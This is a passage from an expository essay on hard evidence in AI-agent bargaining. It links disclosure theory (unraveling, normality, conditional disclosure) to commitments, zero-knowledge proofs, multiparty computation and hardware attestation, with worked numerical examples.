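# Cryptographic and hardware tools for hard evidence between AI agents

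## Private information in bargaining and what disclosure theory means by hard evidence

When two parties bargain over a price, the buyer usually knows what the good is worth to it, the seller usually knows the lowest price it would take, and neither has much reason to tell the other. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with people and firms in mind. It also arises when two companies' AI agents negotiate over machine parts, freight or computing time. An AI agent is a program that acts on general instructions without supervision at every step, and the person or firm it negotiates for is its principal.

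Two such agents can learn little from each other's unsupported claims, since either can write whatever suits its principal. Several technologies may provide stronger evidence. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs and learn only the result. Some processors can sign a report stating which program they are running. With tools like these, an agent might be able to prove true claims about its principal but not false ones. Economists call such proof hard evidence, and their theories of disclosure mostly assume it exists.

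### Two agents and one price

Suppose one agent is selling a used industrial robot for a firm that would rather keep it than take less than $40,000, and another agent is buying for a firm that values the robot at $60,000. Here the firms' valuations are also their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each would still trade. Any price between $40,000 and $60,000 leaves both firms better off, but more for one means less for the other, which Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, called the "distributional" aspect of bargaining. So the seller's agent hints that it cannot go below $55,000, the buyer's agent says that its budget ends at $45,000, and a deal that would have created $20,000 of value may fall through.

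Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in general no procedure can rescue all such deals. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible good. Each side knows its own valuation and treats the other's as an independent random draw from a continuous range. The two ranges overlap, so the parties cannot be sure in advance whether they should trade. Under these conditions, no procedure can meet all four of these requirements: no party gains by misreporting what it privately knows (incentive compatibility); each side expects not to lose by taking part, whatever its valuation; no outsider puts in money; and the good changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The theorem also applies to informal haggling, because any equilibrium of any bargaining game has an equivalent procedure in which both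 sides honestly report their valuations to a coordinator.

The size of the loss depends on how the valuations are distributed. If both are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure trades only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Seven out of sixteen worthwhile trades then fail to happen, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties still collect about 84 percent of the possible gains. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best procedure always captures at least half of the possible gains, and that for some pairs of distributions it captures barely more than half. The theorem has exceptions when only a few valuations are possible. For example, if the seller's is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade.

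The result depends on each party being free to report any valuation, whatever its true one. Suppose instead that both sides could prove their exact valuations, and had to follow a rule that they trade only if both provide proof and the buyer's valuation is higher, at a price midway between the two valuations. Every worthwhile trade would then go through, and neither side could misreport its valuation. Something would have to enforce the rule, since a seller who has seen the buyer's proof would rather charge the buyer's full valuation. Still, the impossibility arises largely because the parties can't prove what they say.

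### Talk, evidence and what evidence proves

A party's type is everything it privately knows that matters to the bargain, including its valuation or cost and which documents it holds. Two buyers with the same valuation but different documents are therefore different types. Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing and that every type can send, such as "Our budget ends at 45." Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) point out in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* that talk conveys nothing credible when the speaker wants the same response whatever the facts are, and a seller who wants a high price is usually in that position.

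Hard evidence is something that a party can present only if a claim about its type is true. Bull and Watson (2000), in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, use "hard" for evidence that rules out some contingencies, which comes to much the same thing. To make the idea exact, theorists write down an evidence structure: for each type t, the set E(t) of pieces of evidence that this type is able to present. If a party then presents some piece e, the other side can conclude that the party's type lies in

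{t : e ∈ E(t)},

the set of all types that could have presented e. Anything beyond that is a guess about motives.

In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, a pianist can play a sonata or bang on the keys at random, while someone who can't play the piano can only bang. A sonata therefore proves that the player is a pianist, but banging proves nothing, because both could do it. They also mention a deed to a house with the presenter's name on it. Strictly, the deed proves that the presenter has owned a house or has acquired a forged deed. Whether it counts as hard evidence of ownership depends on whether the possible types include forgers, and someone has to decide that before the formula can be used.

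### How silence unravels

The best-known result about hard evidence is that a seller who can prove its quality may end up having to prove it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed this.

Suppose a machine is worth 20, 40, 60 or 80 to the buyer, each with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. The seller can prove the exact value or stay silent, and the buyer pays whatever it expects the machine to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would pay the average, 50. But a seller whose machine is worth 80 can get 80 by proving it. Once the buyer expects this, it infers that a machine without proof is worth 20, 40 or 60, and the price of such a machine drops to 40.

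| Qualities still silent | Price the buyer pays for silence | Highest quality that gains by proof |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 80 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | none |

This process is called unraveling. The seller with quality 60 would already gain by proof in the top row, but the order in which sellers drop out doesn't change the result. By the end the buyer knows every quality, even though no seller was ordered to disclose. The average price over all four qualities is still 50, so being able to prove quality has gained sellers nothing as a group and has only moved money from the owners of bad machines to the owners of good ones.

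A seller gains nothing by being vague. Grossman imagines boxes that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. A seller who states that a box holds at least six apples must have exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The buyer assumes the seller is the worst type that could have made the claim, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the seller's best reply is to disclose everything.

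Grossman's claims are hard because the seller backs them with a warranty. For example, the buyer of a diamond can return it if an objective party finds that it weighs less than promised. Milgrom suggests product demonstrations and laws on truth in advertising. Both authors were thinking of courts and physical measurement rather than cryptography, with most of the checking done after the sale.

The argument rests on four assumptions, and each is a place where a real negotiation can depart from it.

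- The buyer knows that the seller has the evidence. Milgrom remarks that his model in effect lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." If some owners of good machines have lost their papers, silence can be innocent, and unraveling may stop partway.
- Showing the evidence costs nothing. If proof cost 15 in the example, sellers with qualities 60 and 80 would still pay for it, but the seller with quality 40 would net 25 by proof and 30 by silence, and would keep quiet. The cost need not be a fee. An audit file may give away trade secrets along with the one figure that matters.
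- Nobody can forge the evidence. Where a party can lie at a price, the analysis changes, and an honest party may have to spend more to be believed.
- The buyer reads silence sceptically. A naive buyer who goes on paying 50 for machines without proof gives the owners of the two worst qualities every reason to say nothing.

A further condition is that a more favorable belief by the buyer must bring the seller a higher price. Ben-Porath and colleagues show what happens when the receiver can only accept or reject. At a fixed price of 45, a buyer who has seen no proof accepts because the machine's expected value is 50. The owner of the best machine therefore sells at 45 with or without proof and has no reason to produce any. It is then a stable outcome for every seller to stay silent, but it is also stable for the buyer to insist on proof and reject any machine worth less than 45. A purchasing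 agent that faces posted prices could end up in either outcome.

### A coin that can only be shown

Unraveling makes hard evidence look stronger than it usually is, because in the example every quality had its own certificate. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, begin with a case in which evidence can prove one state but not the other. Someone returns from an archaeological expedition and either has found a rare coin (state Y) or has not (state N). An outside enforcer, such as a court, will make a decision based on what that person shows. Someone who has the coin can produce it or hide it, and the enforcer cannot search every place it might be. If E gives the options for what to show in each state, then E(Y) = {coin, nothing} and E(N) = {nothing}, so producing the coin proves Y, while producing nothing is consistent with either state.

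The example is meant to show that the evidence a party can present depends on the facts, and that only that party can decide whether to present it.

How much harm the asymmetry does depends on whether finders gain by showing the coin. If a museum pays a reward for it, every finder comes forward, and the museum can safely infer that anyone who shows no coin has none. If the law instead requires finders to hand the coin over to the state, nobody shows one, and a person who found nothing cannot prove that they aren't hiding a coin. Assuming that everyone who shows no coin is hiding one would not help, because it would only punish those who found nothing.

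For the mathematics to stay manageable, theorists like evidence structures to have one more property, which Bull and Watson named normality. In words, each type has one piece of evidence that proves as much as all its evidence together. In symbols, for every type t there is some e*(t) in E(t) such that, for every type t′,

if e*(t) ∈ E(t′), then E(t) ⊆ E(t′).

Anyone who can present t's best evidence can also present everything else that t could, so the remaining items would add nothing. The coin example is normal because the best evidence is the coin in state Y and nothing in state N. Normality also holds whenever a party can freely hand over any combination of its documents, because the full set is then its best evidence.

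It fails when something limits how much a party can show. In Ben-Porath and colleagues' version of the piano example, some people play only classical music, some only blues, some both and some neither, and there is time for only one piece. Someone who plays both can prove that they play classical or that they play blues, but not that they play both. A negotiation protocol that accepted only one document per offer would limit an agent in the same way.

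When normality fails, the order in which agents make claims and show evidence can matter. Bull and Watson give an example with three states, X, Y and Z, which both parties know but the enforcer does not. One party, the payer, can show document Q in state X, document R in state Z, and either one but not both in state Y. The payer should owe the other party a payment in X and Z and nothing in Y. No procedure in which both parties speak and show their evidence at the same time can achieve this. In state Y the other party would like to claim X or Z. The payer could refute X by showing R, or Z by showing Q, but it has to pick a document before it hears the claim. If the other party must name the state first, the payer can choose its document in reply, so every false claim fails and the right payments follow. Under normality the order never matters, because a party can show its best evidence at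 the outset.

### Which way each side wants to prove

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, the seller proves the quality of the good, which raises what the buyer is willing to pay. But each side in a negotiation uses the other's valuation or cost to judge how good a price it can get, so a buyer gains by proving that its valuation is low, and a seller gains by proving that its cost is high.

As a numerical example, suppose the price is halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation, and a side that doesn't know the other's figure uses the average. Let the seller's cost be 40, which both sides know, and let the buyer's valuation be 60 or 100 with equal probability. If the buyer stays silent, the seller assumes a valuation of 80 and the price is 60. A buyer with a valuation of 60 gains nothing at that price, but it can lower the price to 50 by proving its valuation. Once such buyers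 do so, sellers infer that a silent buyer's valuation is 100, and the price for silent buyers rises to 70. Unraveling therefore starts with the buyers who have the lowest valuation, and the sceptical inference from silence is that a buyer can pay more. The same reasoning applies to sellers, except that those with the highest cost disclose first. If the buyer's valuation is known to be 100 and the seller's cost is 40 or 80 with equal probability, a silent seller gets 80 and a seller who proves the higher cost gets 90. Once high-cost sellers disclose, a silent seller gets only 70.

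The buyer needs evidence that no type with a higher valuation could show, and the seller needs evidence that no type with a lower cost could show. The buyer's task is probably harder. Schelling observed that people can prove the truth about their costs or income by opening books that a reputable firm has audited. A seller's costs leave invoices, which the seller can produce like the coin, though it may keep quiet about a rebate. A buyer can most easily produce evidence of money, orders and plans, all of which suggest a high valuation. A low valuation is more often a matter of what is missing, and then the buyer, like the honest traveller with no coin, has nothing to produce.

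Proof also helps a buyer less when the seller can name a final price. A buyer who proves a valuation of exactly 60 will get an offer of 60 or just under it, and gain little or nothing. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives this as the reason unraveling breaks down in monopoly pricing. Because no type strictly gains by revealing itself completely, outcomes ranging from silence to full disclosure can all be equilibria.

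A buyer in that position may still gain by proving less. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, compare buyers who can only prove their exact valuation or say nothing with buyers who can prove that it lies within some range. When the seller is a monopolist, no buyer gains from the first kind of evidence, but buyers can gain from the second. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no one discloses anything, the seller charges 1/2 and buyers with lower valuations don't buy. Now suppose buyers in the upper half prove only that their valuations are between 1/2 and 1, buyers between 1/4 and 1/2 prove only that, and so on downwards. The seller's best price for each group is the lowest valuation in its range. The upper half still pays 1/2, and the others can now buy at prices they can afford. The buyer's expected gain rises from 1/8 to 1/6,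 and the seller's expected revenue rises from 1/4 to 1/3. This suggests that when designing tools for agents, the precision of a proof matters about as much as its soundness.

The other way for a buyer to be believed is to change the facts. Schelling's buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. His claim is now true, and he can prove it by showing the seller the bet. This is a strategic commitment, a course of action that a party has made itself unable to abandon. Cryptographers use "commitment" differently, to mean a sealed value that its maker cannot change later and that others cannot read until it is opened. Sealing the figure $16,000 in this way would not stop a buyer from paying $19,000.

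Views differ on how much of what disclosure theory assumes can be supplied to AI negotiators by cryptography and special hardware. One view is that agents, being software, can disclose private information on conditions they enforce themselves, so a party need not fear what the other side will do with a truthful answer. Another is that disclosure is unnecessary, because the two sides can compute a deal from their private inputs and learn nothing except its terms. A third is that a proof is only as reliable as the record it is based on, and that the hard part is getting someone trustworthy to vouch for the fact.

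## What each tool guarantees, and the evidence structure it creates

These views differ partly over what the tools can do. Suppose a manufacturer spends $40,000 to build a machine, and its agent wants to convince the buyer's agent that the cost is at least $30,000 without revealing the exact figure.

### Commitments

The seller's agent can start by committing to the figure without revealing it. The simplest method uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string and that nobody knows how to run backwards. The agent adds a long random number to "40,000", hashes the two together and sends the buyer the result. To open the commitment later, the agent sends both numbers, and the buyer hashes them and checks that the result matches. Without the random number, the buyer could discover the figure early by hashing 39,000, 40,000, 41,000 and so on until one matched.

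A commitment is hiding if the receiver can't learn the value from it, and binding if the sender can't later open it to a different value. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) uses a construction that also makes it easy to prove things about the committed number. All its arithmetic is modulo a large prime, so only the remainder after division by that prime counts. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, but 23 is enough to show the steps.

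Take the two bases g = 2 and h = 3. Modulo 23, the powers of either base run through the same eleven values before they repeat. Count the cost in units of $10,000, from 0 to 7, so that the seller's figure is 4, or 100 in binary. For each binary digit the seller picks a random exponent from 1 to 10, and raises g to that exponent if the digit is 0, or h if the digit is 1. With the exponents 4, 5 and 3, this gives

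h⁴ = 12, g⁵ = 9, g³ = 8 (mod 23),

and the seller sends the buyer 12, 9 and 8.

The commitment is hiding because each of these numbers is a power of both bases. For example, 12 is both 3⁴ and 2¹⁰. Since the seller chose the exponent at random, the buyer can't learn anything from 12 about which base the seller used, however powerful the buyer's computer is.

Binding depends on the difficulty of finding an exponent. To pass off the first digit as a 0, the seller would have to find the exponent 10, called the discrete logarithm of 12 to the base 2. Here anyone can find it by trying all ten exponents, but cryptographers assume that with large primes nobody can do so in a practical amount of time. A seller who knew both exponents could also divide 10 by 4 modulo 11 to get 8, and learn that 3 = 2⁸. Cheating is therefore at least as hard as finding the discrete logarithm of h. Neither party may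 choose the bases, because a seller who built h as a known power of g could open every digit either way.

In Canetti and colleagues' design, a seller seals a price before hearing the buyer's valuation, and must then either open the price or prove that it is higher than the valuation. The seal stops the seller from changing the price, but does not oblige the seller to trade at that price. The cryptography makes any breach visible, but the seal becomes a strategic commitment only if a visible breach leads to a penalty.

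### Signatures

Anyone can seal any figure, so the seal gives the buyer no reason to believe this one. A digital signature can let someone the buyer trusts more vouch for the figure. The signer generates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It uses the private key to compute a string from a message, and anyone can check that string against the public key. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard requirement that even an attacker who can get signatures on any messages it likes must be unable to produce a valid signature on a new one.

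In the example, an auditor inspects the manufacturer's books and has the manufacturer open its commitment in private. The auditor then signs the numbers 12, 9 and 8, together with a note that they contain this machine's production cost on a certain date. This makes the auditor the issuer of the record. The date is necessary because a signature stays valid when the facts change, so a cost signed in March would still pass the check in December.

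The seller could also have signed the numbers itself. That would prove who made the claim and prevent the seller from denying it later, but it would be no better evidence of the cost than the seller's word. An issuer's signature is only as reliable as the issuer's knowledge and honesty, and signing figures from false books doesn't make them accurate.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

If the seller opened the signed record, the buyer would see the exact cost. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. *zk-Agreements* (2025), a design for confidential contracts, defines such proofs by a relation C(x, w) between a public statement x and a secret witness w. Here x contains the signed numbers 12, 9 and 8 and the bound 3, and w contains the cost 4 and the three exponents. C(x, w) = 1 if the exponents open the numbers to that cost and the cost is at least 3. A proof system needs three properties.

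- Completeness: a prover who has a valid witness can practically always convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover with realistic computing power can convince the verifier, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier could have produced everything it sees by itself. Formally, there is an efficient program, the simulator, that does not have the witness but generates conversations which no practical test can tell from real ones.

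Soundness in this form is not enough for sealed numbers. Because 12 is a power of both bases, "some power of 3 equals 12" is true whichever digit the seller sealed. The seller has to prove that it knows the exponent. *PrivaDE* (2025), a proposal for trading data, therefore uses a stronger notion, proof of knowledge, which requires an extractor, a procedure that could recover the witness from any prover that succeeds. Signatures raise the same issue, since a string that would count as the auditor's valid signature always exists, and the seller has to prove that it has it.

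To prove that it knows the exponent of 3 that gives 12, the seller can proceed as follows.

1. The seller picks a random number, say 7, and sends 3⁷ = 2.
2. The buyer replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The seller multiplies the challenge by its secret exponent 4 and adds 7. This gives 19, and it sends the remainder modulo 11, which is 8.
4. The buyer checks that 3⁸ equals 2 × 12³ modulo 23. Both sides equal 6.

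A seller that doesn't know the exponent can prepare for one challenge by choosing the challenge and the answer first and working out the opening number from them. If it could answer two different challenges after sending the same opening number, the two answers would reveal the exponent. In the example, the answer to challenge 3 was 8 and the answer to challenge 1 would have been 0, which gives (8 − 0)/(3 − 1) = 4. An impostor therefore has to guess the challenge, and its chance of success is one in eleven here and negligible in practice. The buyer learns nothing else from the conversation, because anyone who can pick the challenge in advance can write an equally convincing one without knowing the exponent.

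The seller still has to show that its cost is at least 3. A three-digit binary number is at least 3 exactly when its first or second digit is 1 and its first or third digit is 1. So the seller proves that it knows an exponent of 3 for 12 or for 9, and then that it knows one for 12 or for 8. To hide which of the two it knows, it runs the procedure above for both numbers at once. For the exponent it doesn't know, it fixes the challenge in advance and fakes the conversation. The buyer then sends a single challenge, and the seller's two challenges must add up to it. This determines the other challenge, which the seller can answer only if it knows the exponent for that number. The buyer sees two valid conversations and can't tell which is fake.

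Canetti and colleagues take the "or" procedure from 1994 work by Cramer and others, and extend the method to numbers of any length and to comparisons between two hidden numbers. They estimate that a smartwatch could run their pricing examples. The method also works for any other calculation, since the prover can seal every intermediate digit and prove each step.

These proofs need a live exchange. A common way to avoid this is for the prover to compute the challenge itself by hashing its own earlier messages, which it must fix first. Anyone can then check the proof at any time. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) uses zk-SNARKs, a family of such proofs that are also short. Some zk-SNARKs need a set-up step that generates shared parameters, and whoever runs it can forge proofs if they keep the random numbers it used.

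In a negotiation, it matters whether the other side can pass a proof on. A buyer could forward a supplier's non-interactive proof to a rival. The record of a live exchange normally convinces only someone who knows that the challenge was random. But a buyer could secretly compute its challenge with a hash, which would make the record convincing to others.

All of these guarantees are conditional. Canetti and colleagues compare them to the lock icon in a web browser, which is reliable if certain problems are hard and no attacker has enormous computing power or makes an extremely lucky guess. A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms. Figures sealed by the method above would remain secret even then, because their secrecy doesn't depend on a hard problem. But a seller with such a computer could open old seals to any figure and prove false statements about the sealed figures.

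### Secure multiparty computation

With the tools so far, one side makes a claim and the other checks it. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) instead lets two agents find out whether a deal is possible without either revealing its figure. Its guarantee is defined by comparison with an ideal mediator that takes both sides' inputs and returns only the result. In *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols*, Canetti requires the protocol to be "just as good" as this mediator, meaning that anything a cheating party can achieve in the protocol, it could also have achieved with the mediator.

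Human mediators don't always keep secrets. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski recount how Goethe tried to learn what his publisher would pay for a poem by leaving a secret reserve price with his lawyer. If the publisher bid at least that much, he would get the poem at the reserve price. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount.

Two agents can use a garbled circuit instead of the lawyer. They first write their question, such as "Is the buyer's valuation at least the seller's cost?", as a network of logical operations on bits. The seller's agent gives every connection in the network two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts each operation so that someone with one label for each input can decrypt only the matching output label. It sends the buyer's agent the encrypted network and the labels for the seller's bits. The buyer's agent gets the labels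 for its own bits through oblivious transfer, which prevents the seller's agent from seeing which labels it took. It then decrypts the operations one by one, seeing only random labels, until it reaches a final label that the agents can translate into yes or no.

This basic version is safe only if both agents follow the steps, since a dishonest seller could encrypt a different question. Versions that guard against that need more computation.

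Like a mediator, MPC can't stop a party from submitting a false figure or prevent the result itself from revealing private information. Suppose the agents compute a price halfway between the buyer's valuation of 60 and the seller's cost of 40. The protocol returns only the price of 50, but the buyer knows its own valuation and can work out that the cost is 2 × 50 − 60 = 40. If the protocol had returned only a yes or no on whether the valuation covers the cost, the buyer would have learned only that the cost is no more than 60.

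The mediator would give both sides the result at the same time. For some tasks, including a fair coin toss, no two-party protocol can prevent one side from learning the result and quitting before the other learns it. Many protocols therefore guarantee that any result an honest party receives is correct, but not that it will receive one.

### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) hides data by physical means. The processor isolates a program so that even the machine's operating system can't read or change it. This is of little use to a distant buyer unless the buyer can find out which program is running, which remote attestation makes possible. If the seller's machine runs the program, attestation works as follows.

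1. The processor computes a measurement, which is a hash of the exact program it has loaded.
2. The buyer's agent sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The program creates an encryption key for this conversation and gives the processor the public half, along with the nonce.
4. The processor puts the measurement, nonce and key into a report, called a quote, and signs it with a key that belongs to the chip.
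5. The buyer's agent checks the signature and the certificates that link the chip's key to the manufacturer's root key.
6. If the measurement matches the one it expects, it sends its data, encrypted so that only this program can read it.

D'Onghia and Lioy (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, explain that the nonce prevents the seller from replaying a quote made before someone tampered with the machine. Without the encryption key, the seller could obtain a genuine quote from a TEE and then run the conversation elsewhere. The buyer may leave the checking to a separate verifier, but it then has to trust that verifier. D'Onghia and Lioy add that a large quantum computer could break the signatures behind most attestation today. Replacing these signatures is hardest in firmware, the first layer of software on a chip, because it stays in use for years and is difficult to update.

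Xie and colleagues divide the guarantee into three parts: the program runs faithfully on its inputs, the host learns nothing about its secret memory beyond a stated set of leaks such as message lengths and timing, and nobody without the platform's keys can forge a quote. They assume the hardware is sound and exclude physical attacks. They also warn that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". A measurement is only a hash, so the buyer can rely on it only if someone has read the source code and confirmed that it compiles to that hash.

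Agents may be able to check small programs by reading the code themselves. Xie and colleagues built a relay that carries requests between AI agents and model providers and requires the user to trust only 851 lines of code. When they planted ten violations of the relay's rules in the code, one off-the-shelf coding agent found eight and another found all ten. A complete negotiating agent would be much harder to check. If its program loads a language model or its principal's instructions after the measurement, the quote doesn't cover them unless the program hashes them and adds the hash to the report.

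### What each tool adds to a party's evidence

In disclosure theory, a tool's effect depends on what evidence it lets each type of agent present. If every type can present an item, the item proves nothing about the agent's type.

| Tool | Who can present it | What the other side can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Bare commitment | Every type, for any figure | The party fixed this figure by a certain time |
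| Opened signed record | Only a party with that record | Everything in the record, if the issuer is right |
| Zero-knowledge proof over a signed record | Any party whose record makes the statement true | That statement, if the issuer is right |
| MPC | Every type, with any input | Only what the result implies |
| Attestation | Only a party running that program in a genuine TEE | Which program is running |

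A bare commitment is still useful for its timing. If two agents seal their opening offers and then reveal them together, neither can adjust its offer to the other's. But they need a rule that each agent may seal only one offer. Otherwise an agent could seal 30, 40 and 50 separately and open whichever turned out best.

Opening a signed record gives all-or-nothing evidence. A type whose record is r can present r or nothing, so E(t) = {r, nothing}. Ali and colleagues call this simple evidence in their work on personalized pricing. A more realistic version, named after the economist Ronald Dye, also includes types with the same cost but no record, for whom E(t) = {nothing}. An agent that presents nothing may therefore have no record to present, rather than be hiding one.

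Simple evidence does not help a buyer who faces a monopolist, but Ali and colleagues show that it can help when sellers compete. In their example, two sellers with no production costs are at opposite ends of a line of length 2, and the buyer's cost of dealing with each equals its distance from that seller. If the buyer can't disclose its location, both sellers charge 2. If a buyer near the right-hand end proves its location only to the left-hand seller, that seller cuts its price to 0 to have any chance of a sale. The right-hand seller infers that the buyer is nearby, but charges only 1 because it has to compete with the other offer. This works as long as the right-hand seller doesn't see the proof. If the left-hand seller forwarded it, the right-hand seller could charge up to 2 again, depending on how close the buyer was. The buyer would therefore be better off with a proof that the left-hand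 seller can't forward.

With a zero-knowledge proof over signed data, a party can be as precise or as vague as it likes. If 𝒮 is the class of statements that the software can prove, each statement being the set of types for which it is true, then

E(t) = {S ∈ 𝒮 : t ∈ S}.

If 𝒮 contains every set of types, the party can prove any true statement about its type and no false one. Grossman and Milgrom assumed this, as do Ali and colleagues in *From Design to Disclosure*. If 𝒮 contains all intervals of valuations, the party has the rich evidence of the pricing model, in which a buyer could benefit even when the seller is a monopolist.

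In practice 𝒮 contains only what the issuer has recorded and what someone has written software to prove. *OreProof* (2026), a system for tracing minerals through supply chains, claims verifiability only for the particular statements it implements. The other side also has to know what to ask. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) describes a buyer who gets a bad deal because it never thought to ask how the good reacts to neglect. Sceptical inference doesn't help this buyer, because it can't infer anything from silence on a question it hasn't thought of. The statement can also be valuable information in itself, since an inventor who proves that a secret process produces a certain property reveals that the property is achievable.

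Zero knowledge also doesn't prevent the other side from drawing conclusions from the choice of statement. In the earlier example of a monopolist, suppose a buyer with valuation 0.4 proves only that its valuation is at most 1/2. In the equilibrium that Ali and colleagues construct, the seller reasons that the buyer would have proved "at most 1/4" if it could, concludes that the valuation is between 1/4 and 1/2, and charges 1/4. The seller infers the lower limit from the buyer's motives, since the proof reveals only the upper limit.

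MPC replaces a mediator, such as the coordinator to whom both sides report in Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis. It adds nothing to E(t), because a party can enter any valuation, regardless of its true one. The agents can have the protocol check an issuer's signature on each input, but the evidence then comes from the signature.

Attestation proves something about a party's type only insofar as the type includes the program the party runs. That program can matter, for example if it deletes what it has learned when talks fail. To provide evidence about costs, the program needs a trustworthy source of cost data. A TEE could read the auditor's signed record and report only that the cost is at least $30,000. This would give the buyer much the same evidence as a zero-knowledge proof, but the buyer would have to trust the chip and its maker rather than mathematics.

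### When cryptographic evidence is normal

Under normality, a procedure can ask each party for its single best piece of evidence. Signed records satisfy normality whenever a party can open them in full. If the record identifies the party's type exactly, no other type can present it, and nothing else the party shows could add to it. Dye's version is also normal, because a party without a record can present only "nothing", which every other type can also present.

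Proofs of a lower limit are normal even if the party can't open the record. A seller with cost c can prove "at least b" for every b up to c. Its best evidence is "at least c", and any seller who can prove that can also prove "at least b" for every smaller b. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) describes the general structure, in which each type can reveal itself or any type below it.

Normality can fail when a party may show only a limited number of proofs. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2023), in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, give a minimal example with three types, where

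E(θ₁) = {e₁}, E(θ₂) = {e₂}, E(θ₃) = {e₁, e₂},

and a party can present only one item. Let e₁ be a proof that a supplier's cost is at least $30,000, and e₂ a proof that it delivered on time all year. A supplier who could prove either has no way to distinguish itself from both of the others. A credential that becomes invalid after one use would create this problem if its holder had to choose which of the two facts to prove with it.

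Unlike a paper document, a single zero-knowledge proof can cover a combined statement such as "the cost is at least $30,000 and every delivery was on time", which only the third supplier could prove. A limit of one proof is therefore harmless if the software can join statements with "and", but not if the other side accepts only a fixed list of separate statements.

Not every limit breaks normality. In an example from Bull and Watson, one type has no documents and the other has two but can show only one at a time. Either document proves as much as both would, because anyone who has one also has the other. A single-use certificate of funds is similar if every buyer either has no certificate or can show one to either of two sellers but not to both.

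Where normality fails, a random demand can make up for much of the loss. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz consider contracts that can require a party to present a particular item, with a large penalty if it doesn't. Suppose a supplier claims to be the third type, and the contract requires either e₁ or e₂, chosen at random. A supplier with both can always comply, but one with only e₁ fails half the time, so a large enough penalty deters the false claim. The random challenge in a zero-knowledge proof catches impostors in the same way.

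The power to require evidence can matter even when the structure is normal. In another of their examples, each of two types can prove which it is or stay silent, and the aim is to give each type the outcome it likes less. If silence is allowed, the rule must assign it an outcome, and the type that prefers that outcome will stay silent. Requiring proof avoids this, and a negotiating platform could require it by rejecting messages without a proof. A penalty for silence that every type dislikes, such as a large payment, would also work.

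Limits on the number of proofs also need to be enforced. A program in a TEE could count how often a buyer has used its certificate of funds and refuse a second use. But Xie and colleagues note that a host may restore an older version of such a program's stored data. If the program has no defence against this, the buyer could reset the count to zero and use the same $60,000 to support two purchases.

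## The case for agents that disclose only on conditions they can enforce

A party that can prove something may still keep quiet, because the other side could use the proof against it. If a buyer proves its valuation to a seller who has the last word on price, it will pay nearly that much, and an investor who has seen an inventor's idea may no longer need the inventor. Supporters of conditional disclosure think AI agents could avoid this problem because they are software. Before sharing information, one agent can inspect another's program to see how it would use that information. Agents can also forget at will, which people can't do. A party could then disclose only if the other side has bound itself to a deal or will forget the information if there is no deal.

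### An army with a weak point

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the problem with two countries on the verge of war. The numbers here replace the paper's symbols. The disputed territory is worth 100. Country A offers country B a share, and if B refuses, they fight for all of it. B knows whether its army is strong, with a 70 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 30 percent chance. A considers the two equally likely. Fighting reduces A's payoff by 20 and B's by 10.

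A strong B expects 70 − 10 = 60 from war and won't accept less, while a weak B expects only 20. If A offers 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If A offers 20, it keeps 80 when B is weak. When B is strong, A has to fight and expects 30 − 20 = 10. Offering 20 therefore gives A an average of 45, so A offers 20, and a strong B goes to war even though war destroys 30.

B could prove its strength by letting A's inspectors into its bases, but they would also learn which of two places is B's weak point. Suppose that A gains 5 and B loses 10 if A makes a sneak attack on the weak point, and that A loses more than 5 if it attacks the other place. A won't attack if it has to guess. After an inspection, A would offer a strong B 60 and then attack anyway, which leaves B with 50. A strong B does better by saying nothing and fighting, so unraveling never starts.

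Now suppose B opens its bases only if A has bound itself to concede 70 to a strong B and 30 to a weak one, and to leave the weak point alone. A strong B then gets 70 instead of 60, a weak B gets 30 instead of 20, and A's average rises from 45 to 50.

B needs these conditions only because it can't prove its strength without also revealing its weak point. In an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton note that if B could prove only its strength, strong countries would do so, others could infer that silent countries were weak, and the weak point would stay secret. A zero-knowledge proof over a trusted inspector's signed report might make this possible. But DiGiovanni and Clifton expect that AI agents will sometimes have no such option. An agent that can prove something only by sharing its source code, or the parameters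 of a neural network without cleanly separated parts, may also expose everything else the code or parameters contain.

### Devices that disclose only to their match

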